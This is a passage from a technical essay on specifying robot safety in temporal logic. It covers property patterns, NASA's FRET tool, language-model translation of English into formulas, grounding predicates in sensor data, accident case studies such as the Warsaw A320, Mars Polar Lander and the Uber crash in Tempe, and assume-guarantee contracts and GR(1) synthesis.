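One such feature is the habitual sentence. "The door will open when you approach" can describe what the door always does or what it will do on one occasion, and someone who reads it the second way leaves out "always". Another is that "and" often means "and then". "She got on a horse and rode into the sunset" describes two events in order, but ∧ requires both conditions to hold in the same state. The missing X in the dose formula fits this explanation. Gordon also points to narrative time, the assumption that time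 moves forward with each clause, as in a story.

Gordon did the labelling alone, and a mistake that fits a linguistic explanation may still have been a slip. English also can't explain every mistake, because many people misjudged "until" when they had only a formula and a trace, with no sentence to translate. The formula did contain the English word "until", though, since most of the surveys spelled out the operators. If Gordon is even partly right, asking an author "every time, or just this once?" may prevent more errors than another lesson on the operators.

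### Patterns and restricted English

One remedy is to adapt existing formulas instead of writing them from scratch. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a catalogue of property patterns, based on specifications from industry and research. The user first picks a pattern, such as absence (something never happens) or response (one event follows another), and then a scope, which is the part of the trace where the pattern applies. The user then copies the catalogue's formula for that pattern and scope and replaces its letters with predicates.

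Take a robot with a seat, which must not move from when a patient sits down to when the patient gets up. The pattern is absence of *moving*, and two scopes look suitable. "Between sitting and rising" gives

G ((sits ∧ ¬rises ∧ F rises) → (¬moving U rises))

while "after sitting, until rising" gives

G ((sits ∧ ¬rises) → (¬moving W rises))

The formulas differ only if the patient never gets up. In that case the first imposes no constraint, so the robot may drive off with the patient on board, whereas the second requires it to stay still. The catalogue shows the two options side by side, but the user still has to choose between them. Someone writing directly in LTL might never notice that there are two.

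Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, did the same for robots, because earlier catalogues had not covered their missions. Their opening example is a robot that must "visit the kitchen and the office". This has at least three translations:

- F kitchen ∧ F office: both, in any order.
- F (kitchen ∧ F office): the kitchen, and the office at that point or later.
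- F (kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen): the same, with no visit to the office before the kitchen.

A robot that goes to the office and then the kitchen satisfies only the first formula. If it then returns to the office, it also satisfies the second, but not the third. The extra condition in the third formula is an absence pattern from the older catalogue.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how FRET then produces the temporal logic formula, explains it in words and with a diagram, and offers a simulator in which the engineer can try out traces. FRET also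 keeps the original sentence alongside the FRETISH version. A second tool, Ogma, takes the formula and information about its variables as input for building a runtime monitor.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET on a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements in ordinary English, which one of them had helped to derive from an analysis of the hazards in an earlier study. One says that the robot shall stop if it loses track of the user. In FRETISH this became "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped", and FRET generated

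G ((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

with the predicates shortened here. It has the same shape as the "coming near" formula above. FRETISH marks the difference between the two triggers with a single word, since "whenever" in place of "upon" would make the condition apply in every state where tracking is lost. As it stands, the formula only covers the moment of loss. Taken alone, it would allow the robot to start moving again one step later, still without knowing where the user is.

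Other requirements needed clarification from an expert on the dressing task before the researchers could formalise them. "Timely" meant within five time steps in one requirement and within 30 seconds in another. One requirement was for the robot to track the user, give an alert at a set boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, so an alert alone might have been enough. The researchers split it into three requirements, one of which was identical to a requirement derived from a different hazard. They ended up with 117 distinct requirements after about ten hours of discussion with the expert, spread over ten weeks.

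Writing requirements in FRETISH can also introduce errors. Four of the 117 requirements have no timing field, and for these FRET defaults to "eventually", the weakest of the four readings of the stopping rule. In another case, two different requirements became the same FRETISH sentence. One was that the robot should listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, and the other was that it should fall silent when the user speaks. The shared sentence expresses only the second. *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, a 2025 report on two earlier robotics projects, also identifies the lack of quantifiers as a shortcoming, since engineers would need them to write "for every person in the room".

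Most of the evidence on whether FRET reduces errors comes from what its users say about it. An industrial partner in *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a paper on an aircraft engine controller, found it useful "because it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. The dressing robot case supports this, since much of the benefit came from questions the engineers had to answer before they could fill in the fields.

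### Translation by language models

Language models can also write the formula, but when they fail, the syntax has typically been correct and the meaning wrong. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without worked examples. One of its wrong answers used the "at once" reading and made the system set an output at the very moment it entered a mode, which the requirement did not demand. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a system whose formulas were syntactically correct 93.7% of the time and had the right meaning 27.8% of the time. On the same test, GPT-4o got the meaning right 14.7% of the time, even with five examples.

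GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do much better. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of English sentences with known formulas. An answer counted as correct if it permitted the same traces as the reference formula.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best fine-tuned small model | Schön and colleagues' translator |
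|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences about five colours, with formula shapes absent from the training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% | 83.6% | 95.4% |

The last column shows their own system, which is small enough to run on a robot without a network connection. It answers a few multiple-choice questions about each command instead of writing text. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the questions are whether there is a place to visit, which one, whether there is a place to avoid, and which one. A fixed program then assembles the formula from standard patterns, including those of Dwyer and Menghi, so the syntax is always correct. For nested sentences that no list of questions covers, a second version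 builds the formula from the outside in, choosing one symbol for each gap. The first version takes about a second per command on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

The scores depend a great deal on how varied the sentences are. The rover's commands combine up to three requirements from eleven families of patterns, all of which the translator's questions cover by design. Eight patterns cover 674 of the 678 robot instructions. The colour sentences are the hardest because their formulas nest operators in unfamiliar ways. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), who created the colour test, found in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* that models fail more often as the nesting gets deeper. Sentence length predicts failure less consistently, so a short sentence can still be risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found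 no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 is now below that on two of the three test sets, but both use a narrow range of patterns. A narrow range may be enough for a robot with a fixed set of duties.

Another approach is to compare several models' translations of the same sentence and find where they disagree. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gets four candidate formulas from two models, each run at two randomness settings. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a small machine that accepts exactly the traces the formula permits. It then subtracts one automaton from another to find short traces that some candidates accept and others reject. A panel of language-model judges decides whether the English sentence allows each trace, and the models that wrote the formulas revise them based on the verdicts. The loop normally ends when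 the surviving candidates need few corrections and two of them nearly agree.

This replaces the hard question of whether a formula is right with easier ones, such as whether the robot may drive on while the nurse is still there. The outcome then depends on how the judges read the English. If all the candidates share a mistake, the loop finds no disagreement and stops at once. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because the models in their tests were all right much more often than they were all wrong in the same way.

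Before testing NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues checked the benchmarks that earlier work had used. In one, 76% of the test questions also appeared in the training data. Others contained sentences with no single right answer, such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 stand for places. As in the kitchen and office example, it is unclear whether the robot may pass through the second place on its way to the first. The answer key allowed it, but Saha and colleagues argue that the writer must have included "first" for a reason.

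They removed 60 such pairs, about 31% of the two datasets affected. On the dataset of synthetic sentences, NeuroSTAR's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 100%. But ordinary prompting with five examples also improved, from 76.5% to 97.4%, so cleaning the data raised the scores far more than the new method did. On the dataset of robot instructions, NeuroSTAR reached 96.4% and ordinary prompting 93.4%. Dropping ambiguous sentences is a fair way to compare translators, but the resulting scores are weak evidence of how well they would handle a ward manager's instructions, which could still be ambiguous.

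Legal text is harder to translate than robot instructions. Saha and colleagues also ran NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each. The four first drafts agreed in meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% of the robot instructions. No reference formulas existed, so the researchers took one of the shortest traces that violated each formula and asked human raters whether it also broke the law. The raters said it did for 89 of the 106 formulas the researchers could check (84%).

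This test can only catch formulas that forbid too much, and one of their showcase results forbids too little. Drivers in Virginia must pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" and stay there until it has passed. Apart from an exception for police directions, NeuroSTAR's formula amounts to

G (ambulance → F (pulled_over ∧ (pulled_over W passed)))

The weak until is suitable because it doesn't assume that the ambulance ever passes. But F sets no deadline, so a car that holds up an ambulance for ten minutes and parks on the shoulder at the end of its journey satisfies the formula. Any trace that violates the formula shows a car that never properly pulls over, which does break the law, so inspecting violations can't reveal the missing deadline.

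A person could read the formula and reject it if it is wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, have models attach a short explanation to each formula and discuss drawing the formula as a timeline, so that people without training in logic can check it. Other researchers have tested whether readers notice a wrong specification.

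### The right structure with the wrong objects

NeuroSTAR's main weakness on the driving code was its vocabulary. Formulas could use only predicates from a list of 352 that a language model had prepared. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists several kinds of behaviour, including speeding and following too closely, but the formula came out as G ¬ego_aggressive_driving ("ego" is the vehicle itself). The logic is fine, but the formula replaces everything the law lists with one undefined predicate. Distances and speed limits often disappeared in the same way. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most translation work has targeted logics with yes-or-no predicates, and so has not had to deal with units, thresholds or measured signals.

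A formula can also use the wrong name for a thing. *GinSign* (English, Walker et al., 2025) gives the example "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." Many translators first replace the phrases with placeholders and produce F (prop1 ∧ F prop2). This has the right structure, but no robot can act on it until something connects the placeholders to the robot's own vocabulary. The robot in the example has actions called *search* and *deliver*, an item called *backpack* and a place called *loading_dock*, but nothing called "bookbag" or "shipping". If the translator matches "bookbag" to an item other than *backpack*, the formula will refer to the wrong object but still pass a syntax check.

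GinSign makes the connection, known as grounding, in two stages. A small language model first chooses the action from the robot's list. Each action takes arguments of fixed types; *deliver*, for example, needs an item and a place. The software discards everything of the wrong type, and the same model picks from what is left. In the warehouse test, the model chooses among 5 actions and then among at most 82 items and places, instead of among every possible combination.

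English and colleagues measured what grounding contributes by scoring each translator twice, once on structure alone and once with the names included. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the structure right every time. With names included, its accuracy was 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for the warehouse, where people's words for things often differ from the system's labels. GinSign scored 98.3%, 93.4% and 95.0% in the same settings. A translator can therefore score perfectly on structure even when most of its warehouse formulas are wrong.

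GinSign's figures come from a single benchmark, built largely by the same group, and depend on the robot's vocabulary being fixed and known in advance. When the researchers held back some warehouse items and places during training and tested the model on those, it scored 67% for matching them, compared with 94% in the main test. The score penalizes both missed and mistaken matches. A hospital robot would meet new names every time a ward moved or the pharmacy changed a supplier.

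## What ties the words in a formula to the physical world?

Matching "bookbag" to *backpack* links a person's words to the robot's vocabulary. The robot still has to link *backpack* to an actual bag, which it can do only through its sensors. The same is true of *near* in the delivery robot's stopping rule, G (near → X ¬moving). The software can't directly observe whether a person is within one metre, so it computes *near* from a sensor signal, and a monitor checks the formula against the computed value.

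Suppose the robot has a laser scanner that sweeps a level plane 40 centimetres above the floor, and the software sets *near* to true when the scanner detects something within a metre. A fallen patient lies below the beam, so the trace has "no" in the *near* column and the formula is true even if the robot drives into the patient. A linen trolley causes the opposite error by making the robot stop when nobody is there. Both errors come from how the software sets *near*, since the formula is right and the software evaluates it correctly.

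### Domain knowledge

*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, sets out what else has to be true for such a formula to protect anyone. They separate the machine, which is the computer system under development, from the environment, which is the part of the world that matters to the project. Whether a person is within a metre is a fact about the environment alone. The scanner's reading and the command to the motors lie on the boundary, where the machine can read or set them. A requirement concerns the environment. Zave and Jackson use "specification" more narrowly than most writers on temporal logic, for statements about the boundary only, since the machine can't be responsible for anything else. Domain knowledge, meaning facts about how the environment works, has to bridge the gap:

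D, S ⊢ R

The requirement R must follow logically from the domain knowledge D and the specification S together. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls this the Zave–Jackson validation formula. Zave has summarised the paper's message about requirements as "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

An automatic handbrake, an example adapted from van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, shows how the argument works and how it fails. The controller can't sense the driver's intention directly, so it infers it from the motor's speed.

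- R: The handbrake comes off only when the driver wants to set off.
- S: The controller sends the release signal when, and only when, its motor reading is "up".
- D1: The handbrake comes off only if the controller sends the release signal.
- D2: The motor reading is "up" only if the motor is speeding up.
- D3: The motor speeds up only if the driver presses the accelerator.
- D4: The driver presses the accelerator only to set off.

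If the handbrake comes off, the controller has sent the signal (D1), so the reading is "up" (S). The motor is therefore speeding up (D2), so the driver has pressed the accelerator (D3) and wants to set off (D4), from which R follows.

But a motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so D3 is false. A driver parked on a hill with the motor running may find the car rolling away after turning on the air conditioning. The sensor reading is accurate and the controller obeys S exactly, so no test of the software against S can find the fault. As van Lamsweerde points out, engineers can weaken or replace a requirement, but they can't change a fact about the world. They could instead change S so that the controller reads the accelerator pedal, which removes the need for D3. The argument would still rely on D4, an expectation about how drivers behave.

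Zave and Jackson also ask for a designation of each basic predicate, an informal but precise account of what the predicate means in the world. For *near*, this might be "some part of a living person, or of an aid they are leaning on, is less than one metre from the robot's shell". Under this designation, the patient's crutches count when the patient is leaning on them. The claim that the scanner detects everyone who fits the description is a separate piece of domain knowledge, and it is false because the scanner misses the fallen patient.

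### Warsaw, 1993: "on the ground"

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. An airliner is not a robot, but software decided when this one could use some of its means of slowing down. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so they should deploy only on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions that the software used:

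- Spoilers: the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Reversers: the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind and banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft didn't register contact on the left side until nine seconds and 755 metres later. Wheel speed didn't release the spoilers in the meantime either. The runway was wet, and the commission thought the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water from the start. The pilots believed both sides were down, but they had no way to override the software. The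 aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft later slowed at an average of 2.1 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its first contact with the runway, and it had 2,030 metres left. This estimate is optimistic because the wings were still carrying part of the weight and braking would have been weaker at first. The commission blamed the accident mainly on the crew's decisions, since the crew could still have aborted the landing, and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor.

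The software met its specification, but the specification's definition of the predicate "on the ground" wrongly excluded an aircraft rolling along a wet runway with its weight mostly on one side. A looser condition, such as one compressed shock absorber, would have released the reversers sooner but given less protection against deploying them during a bounce.

### Mars Polar Lander, 1999: "touchdown"

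NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably had the reverse problem and registered a landing while it was still in the air. NASA lost contact with it on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect ground contact, and the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) explains that the software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two "contact" readings in a row as touchdown. The software could act on the result only once the radar showed an altitude of 40 metres.

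The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could cause a sensor to send a false contact signal. In tests this signal typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two readings in a row. The software then stored "touchdown" and never cleared it.

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored value | May the software act? | On the surface? |
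|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | no contact | no touchdown | no | no |
| Legs unfold | contact, twice in a row | touchdown | no | no |
| The next minute | no contact | touchdown | no | no |
| Altitude of 40 metres | no contact | touchdown | yes | no |

At 40 metres the software checked for faulty sensors by looking for any already signalling contact. The jolt was long over, so the sensor passed. The software would then have found the stored "touchdown" and shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The board found compelling evidence for this explanation, but the lander sent no data during its descent, and SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* acknowledges that other causes remain possible.

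In the lander's software, *touchdown* meant "at some time since monitoring began, a sensor has signalled contact twice in a row", when it should have meant "a leg is touching the ground now". The software requirements called for two consecutive readings from a good sensor but did not require them to be recent, so software that relied on a minute-old jolt complied. A higher-level document had prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but the software requirements omitted this rule. Neither document mentioned the false signals, so the programmers had no reason to expect them. For the next lander, engineers added a line that resets the stored value before each check.

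### Tempe, 2018: "on a collision course"

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The main report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the vehicle first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

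The software assigned each object a class and then, for most classes, a typical goal. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to travel along that lane. The software predicted each object's path from its goal and earlier positions. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

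| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
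| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car was designed to change its plan or take avoiding action if another object's predicted path crossed its own. As a formula, this is roughly G (conflict → avoid). For about four seconds, *conflict* was false, although the woman was walking towards the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limits allowed. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

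The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The car's factory emergency braking was also off, because Uber's system disabled it whenever the software was driving.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed.

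The rule "avoid a conflict" was reasonable, but what counted as a *conflict* depended on predictions that ignored where the woman had just been. The design also lacked a predicate for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians there, and it could predict that a person would cross only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did for her.

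### Why "pedestrian" has no full specification

Engineers could at least write down the Warsaw condition and argue about whether 6.3 tonnes was the right load, but they can't do this for a learned detector, a program that learns to recognise objects from examples. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, conclude that a formal design specification is generally not feasible for such models because they learn their categories from large sets of training data.

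A full specification would have to determine, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian. Even a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and nobody knows a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when a person is in view. With such a formula, developers wouldn't need to train a detector. Instead, they have a collection of images that people have labelled with the right answers, and the model has to generalise from these to all other images. What the model learns can therefore differ from what the designers wanted.

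A plain-English designation is still useful because it tells labellers how to label cases such as a woman pushing a bicycle or a patient under a blanket. Developers can also specify the training data, for instance by requiring enough images of people at night and in wheelchairs. Mohseni and colleagues describe this as a common way to get a partial specification. Such requirements make some gaps less likely, but they don't determine what the detector will do with an image that resembles none of the examples.

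### Rules about consistency over time

Some errors are detectable without knowing the right answer. A car does not turn into a bicycle, and a person in the middle of a road does not vanish. Rules of this kind need a logic that can refer to individual objects, which LTL and STL in their basic forms cannot do. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, is designed for the output of a vision system. For each frame, meaning one camera image, this output is a list of objects, each with a class and a confidence score. A typical TQTL rule looks like this, in slightly simplified notation:

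G x. ∀o in x: (class(o, x) = vehicle ∧ conf(o, x) > 0.7) → G y. (x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → (class(o, y) = vehicle ∧ conf(o, y) > 0.6))

Here "x." stores the current frame number so that the rest of the formula can refer to it, and ∀o means "for every object". If the detector labels an object a vehicle with a confidence above 0.7, the formula requires the label to stay the same for the next five frames, with a confidence above 0.6. The rule applies again in every frame, so if the two thresholds were the same, the label could never change. Because they differ, it can change after the confidence has spent a few frames between 0.6 and 0.7.

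In Tempe, this rule might have detected the period from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, when the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other". The NTSB's table doesn't include confidence scores, but the rule was violated if the score was above 0.7 just before any of the switches away from "vehicle". There would have been enough time to act. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds and still about 50 metres away at 2.7 seconds, and stopping within Uber's own braking limits would have taken about 42 metres.

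However, a car that braked every time a label flickered might brake constantly, and Uber was already worried about false alarms. The rule is therefore probably more useful for testing. Engineers can run it over recorded drives, without anyone labelling the images, and look for the kinds of object that cause flickering. This could have revealed the problem before the crash if the recordings had included someone pushing a bicycle.

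The rule also depends on the software recognising the same object from one frame to the next. At 5.2 seconds the software treated the woman as a new object, so the formula might have had no earlier label to compare. Most importantly, the rule only requires the label to be stable, so a wrong label can satisfy it. If the software had confidently labelled her a vehicle throughout, the formula would have been true in every frame, even though the software kept predicting that she would travel along the next lane.

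A rule about motion would have addressed the actual fault more directly. It could require each object's predicted velocity to stay within 0.5 m/s of its observed velocity over the previous second. A prediction that a woman walking across the road is stationary, or moving along it, violates this rule whatever her label is. The monitor would need its own record of her positions, because the driving software stopped using them each time her class changed. Spatio-temporal perception logic, a later extension of TQTL, makes it easier to write rules about position, such as how much an object's outline in one frame should overlap with its outline in the next.

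### Passing errors on to the planner

A planner can also allow for some of a detector's errors. If tests show that the delivery robot's distance estimates are never wrong by more than 0.2 metres, the robot must keep the estimated distance at 0.7 metres or more to stay at least 0.5 metres from people. The passive safety distance of 1.71 metres from Mitsch and colleagues' formula for this robot likewise becomes 1.91 metres. Some researchers call such an error bound a perception contract, because the planner relies on the detector to meet it as long as conditions such as lighting stay within stated limits. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the bound is domain knowledge that engineers have written down and can test.

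In Tempe the error was in predicting the woman's movement, so a bound on her position would not have helped. The software could have assumed that any object might move in any direction at 2 m/s. An object could then move 7.8 metres, or about two lanes, in 3.9 seconds, so the car would have had to slow down for an object in the next lane whatever its class. But it would also have had to slow down for people standing on the pavement, which brings back the freezing robot problem.

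For a learned detector, the bound is usually statistical, like the confidence regions in the 2026 work on vision-based human–robot collaboration. At 99% confidence per frame and ten frames a second, about 360 of the 36,000 frames in an hour will fall outside the bound. These errors will probably cluster, because an unusual posture or a patch of glare affects many frames in a row. If the detector misses a person completely, the planner has no estimate to add a margin to.

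Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, reviewed safety research up to April 2026 on robot arms that carry out long tasks. They separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence so that readers don't confuse them, as they might when a proof relies on a detector's 99% bound. The areas they list as still immature include methods that make a robot intervene when its uncertainty is high. They also warn that misidentifying an object early on may cause no visible trouble until much later in the task. If a robot arm mistakes a bottle of disinfectant for water, its position estimates can stay within their bounds at every step until it hands the bottle to a patient.

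## What must be assumed about the surroundings, and what if it is false?

The delivery robot's planner adds a margin of 0.2 metres for errors in its distance estimates. This margin protects people only while the errors stay that small. If glare from a wet floor increases them to half a metre, the robot can pass too close to someone even though the planner works as designed. Almost every guarantee about a robot component depends on something outside that component, such as a sensor, another program, the grip of the floor or the behaviour of people. Engineers can state this dependence in a contract.

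A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if A → G is true of every trace it can produce. If A is false on a trace, the contract does not constrain the component there, because A → G is true whether or not G holds.

### Contracts between components

Suppose a vehicle has a planner, which draws a path made of straight segments, and a path follower, which steers along it. Their contracts might be:

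- Planner: if the vehicle is never more than 0.5 metres from its path, then every path stays at least 1 metre from obstacles and has no turn sharper than 30 degrees.
- Follower: if no turn is sharper than 30 degrees, then the vehicle stays within 0.5 metres of its path.

A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A implies A′ and, whenever A holds, G′ implies G. The new contract assumes no more and guarantees no less, so an engineer can swap in a component that satisfies it without rechecking the rest of the vehicle. If a new follower handles turns of up to 45 degrees and stays within 0.3 metres, its contract would refine the old follower's. The contract of a follower that stays within 0.1 metres, but only on turns of up to 20 degrees, would not, because the planner may draw a turn of 25 degrees.

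To compose the two contracts, the engineer checks each component's assumptions against the other component's guarantee. Any assumption that neither guarantee covers, such as the accuracy of the obstacle map, becomes an assumption of the whole vehicle. The combined guarantee is that the vehicle, treated as a point, stays at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle on the map.

This argument works, even though each component relies on the other, because the vehicle starts on its path and neither component can be the first to fail. The follower can fail only after a turn that is too sharp, and the planner can fail only after the vehicle has strayed. The same reasoning does not work for liveness properties. For example, two robots that meet at a doorway might each have the contract "if the other robot eventually goes through, this one eventually goes through". Both can wait forever and still satisfy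 their contracts, because both assumptions are then false.

### Alice at the Urban Challenge

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles on a town-like course with live traffic. Caltech entered Alice, a converted Ford van that ran about 25 programs at once. *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010), a thesis by a member of the team, describes how Alice failed one of the three qualifying tests. The van had to stop at a T-junction, turn left into a stream of 10 to 12 human-driven cars, and keep circling for 30 minutes. On both attempts it behaved unsafely and almost had a collision. It got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, stuttering in the middle of the intersection.

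Three parts of the software together caused this. The planner drew a path with a sharp left turn. The steering controller limited how far the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism. The obstacle avoidance system braked hard whenever the van strayed too far from its path. When the van pulled away slowly, it couldn't turn tightly enough and strayed from the path. The avoidance system then braked, which slowed the van and tightened the steering limit, and the cycle repeated. The team had not seen this fault in thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test driving.

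Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues later worked out what the planner should have guaranteed, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2012). In their model, the largest steering angle is proportional to speed. With values from one of their plots (0.1 radians per m/s, and 3.5 metres between the axles), the tightest circle the van can drive has a radius of about 11 metres at 3 m/s and about 35 metres at 1 m/s.

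They then proved that the van stays within a fixed distance of its path and reaches each waypoint, under two main assumptions. The first is that the planner gives each segment of the path a minimum length and makes the turn at its end sharper only if the segment is longer, because the van has then had more time to settle onto its line. The second is that the brakes come on only above a certain speed and come off before the van gets too slow to steer. Settings that allow sharper turns also require the brakes to stay off until higher speeds. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that the team had never quantified this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. When they broke the assumption about paths in simulation, the stuttering came back.

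*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a monograph that Wongpiromsarn later co-wrote, states that the design was "not inherently flawed" and attributes the failure to an unfortunate choice of parameters. That seems generous, because the 2012 theorem applies only to a van that is moving above a minimum speed and never brakes below it. Alice had to stop completely before the turn, so the theorem does not cover pulling away from the junction. Any system that avoids obstacles must also be able to brake to a standstill. The analysis does explain the failure, but there would still have been no proof for that junction if the planner had satisfied the assumption about paths.

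Formal analysis can also uncover an assumption that nobody knew they were making. DARPA's officials could send Alice commands to pause, run or shut down, and the software read the latest command at the start of each cycle. When the team modelled this in SPIN, a model checker, they found that it was correct only if at least one cycle ran for every command. If officials sent "pause" in the middle of a cycle and "run" before the next cycle began, the software would read only "run" and the van would not stop. The team changed the software to queue the commands and process them one by one.

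### The GR(1) form

When engineers want software to construct the controller, they often write the whole specification as a single contract between the robot and its surroundings. The usual form is GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, which has three kinds of condition on each side:

(startₑ ∧ G stepₑ ∧ GF goalₑ) → (startᵣ ∧ G stepᵣ ∧ GF goalᵣ)

The subscript *e* stands for the environment and *r* for the robot. A starting condition describes the first state, a step rule relates each state to the next, and a recurring goal must come true again and again. There can be several of each. Suppose the delivery robot must pass through a doorway whose frame contains a sensor that reads "clear" when the doorway is empty.

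| | Assumed of the surroundings | Owed by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The sensor reads "clear". | The robot is in the pharmacy. |
| Step rules | If the robot is in the doorway, the sensor does not read "clear" at the next step. | The robot moves into the doorway only when the sensor reads "clear". |
| Recurring goals | The sensor reads "clear" again and again. | The robot visits the ward again and again, and the pharmacy too. |

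Engineers accept these restrictions because they make synthesis much faster. For full LTL, synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For GR(1), it grows with the square of the number of states, although each extra yes-or-no variable can double that number. The restrictions also reflect whether the robot or its surroundings can react to the other. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that in slugs, a widely used GR(1) tool, a step rule for the surroundings can depend on what the robot is doing now but not on its next move.

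### Too weak or too strong

Without the recurring assumption, the doorway specification is unrealizable, because someone could leave a linen trolley in the doorway forever. A stronger assumption, such as "the doorway is always clear unless the robot is in it", makes a controller easy to find. But the first trolley left in the doorway makes that assumption false, and from then on the robot can do anything without violating the specification. A designer therefore wants an assumption just strong enough for a controller to exist. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, a 2008 paper on how to compute such assumptions, shows that there may be no unique weakest one, so the designer still has to choose.

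Besides adding assumptions, engineers can revise a specification that no controller can satisfy, or give the robot new skills. Tumova and colleagues list both among the remedies. For example, a robot that could push a trolley aside would need to assume less about the doorway.

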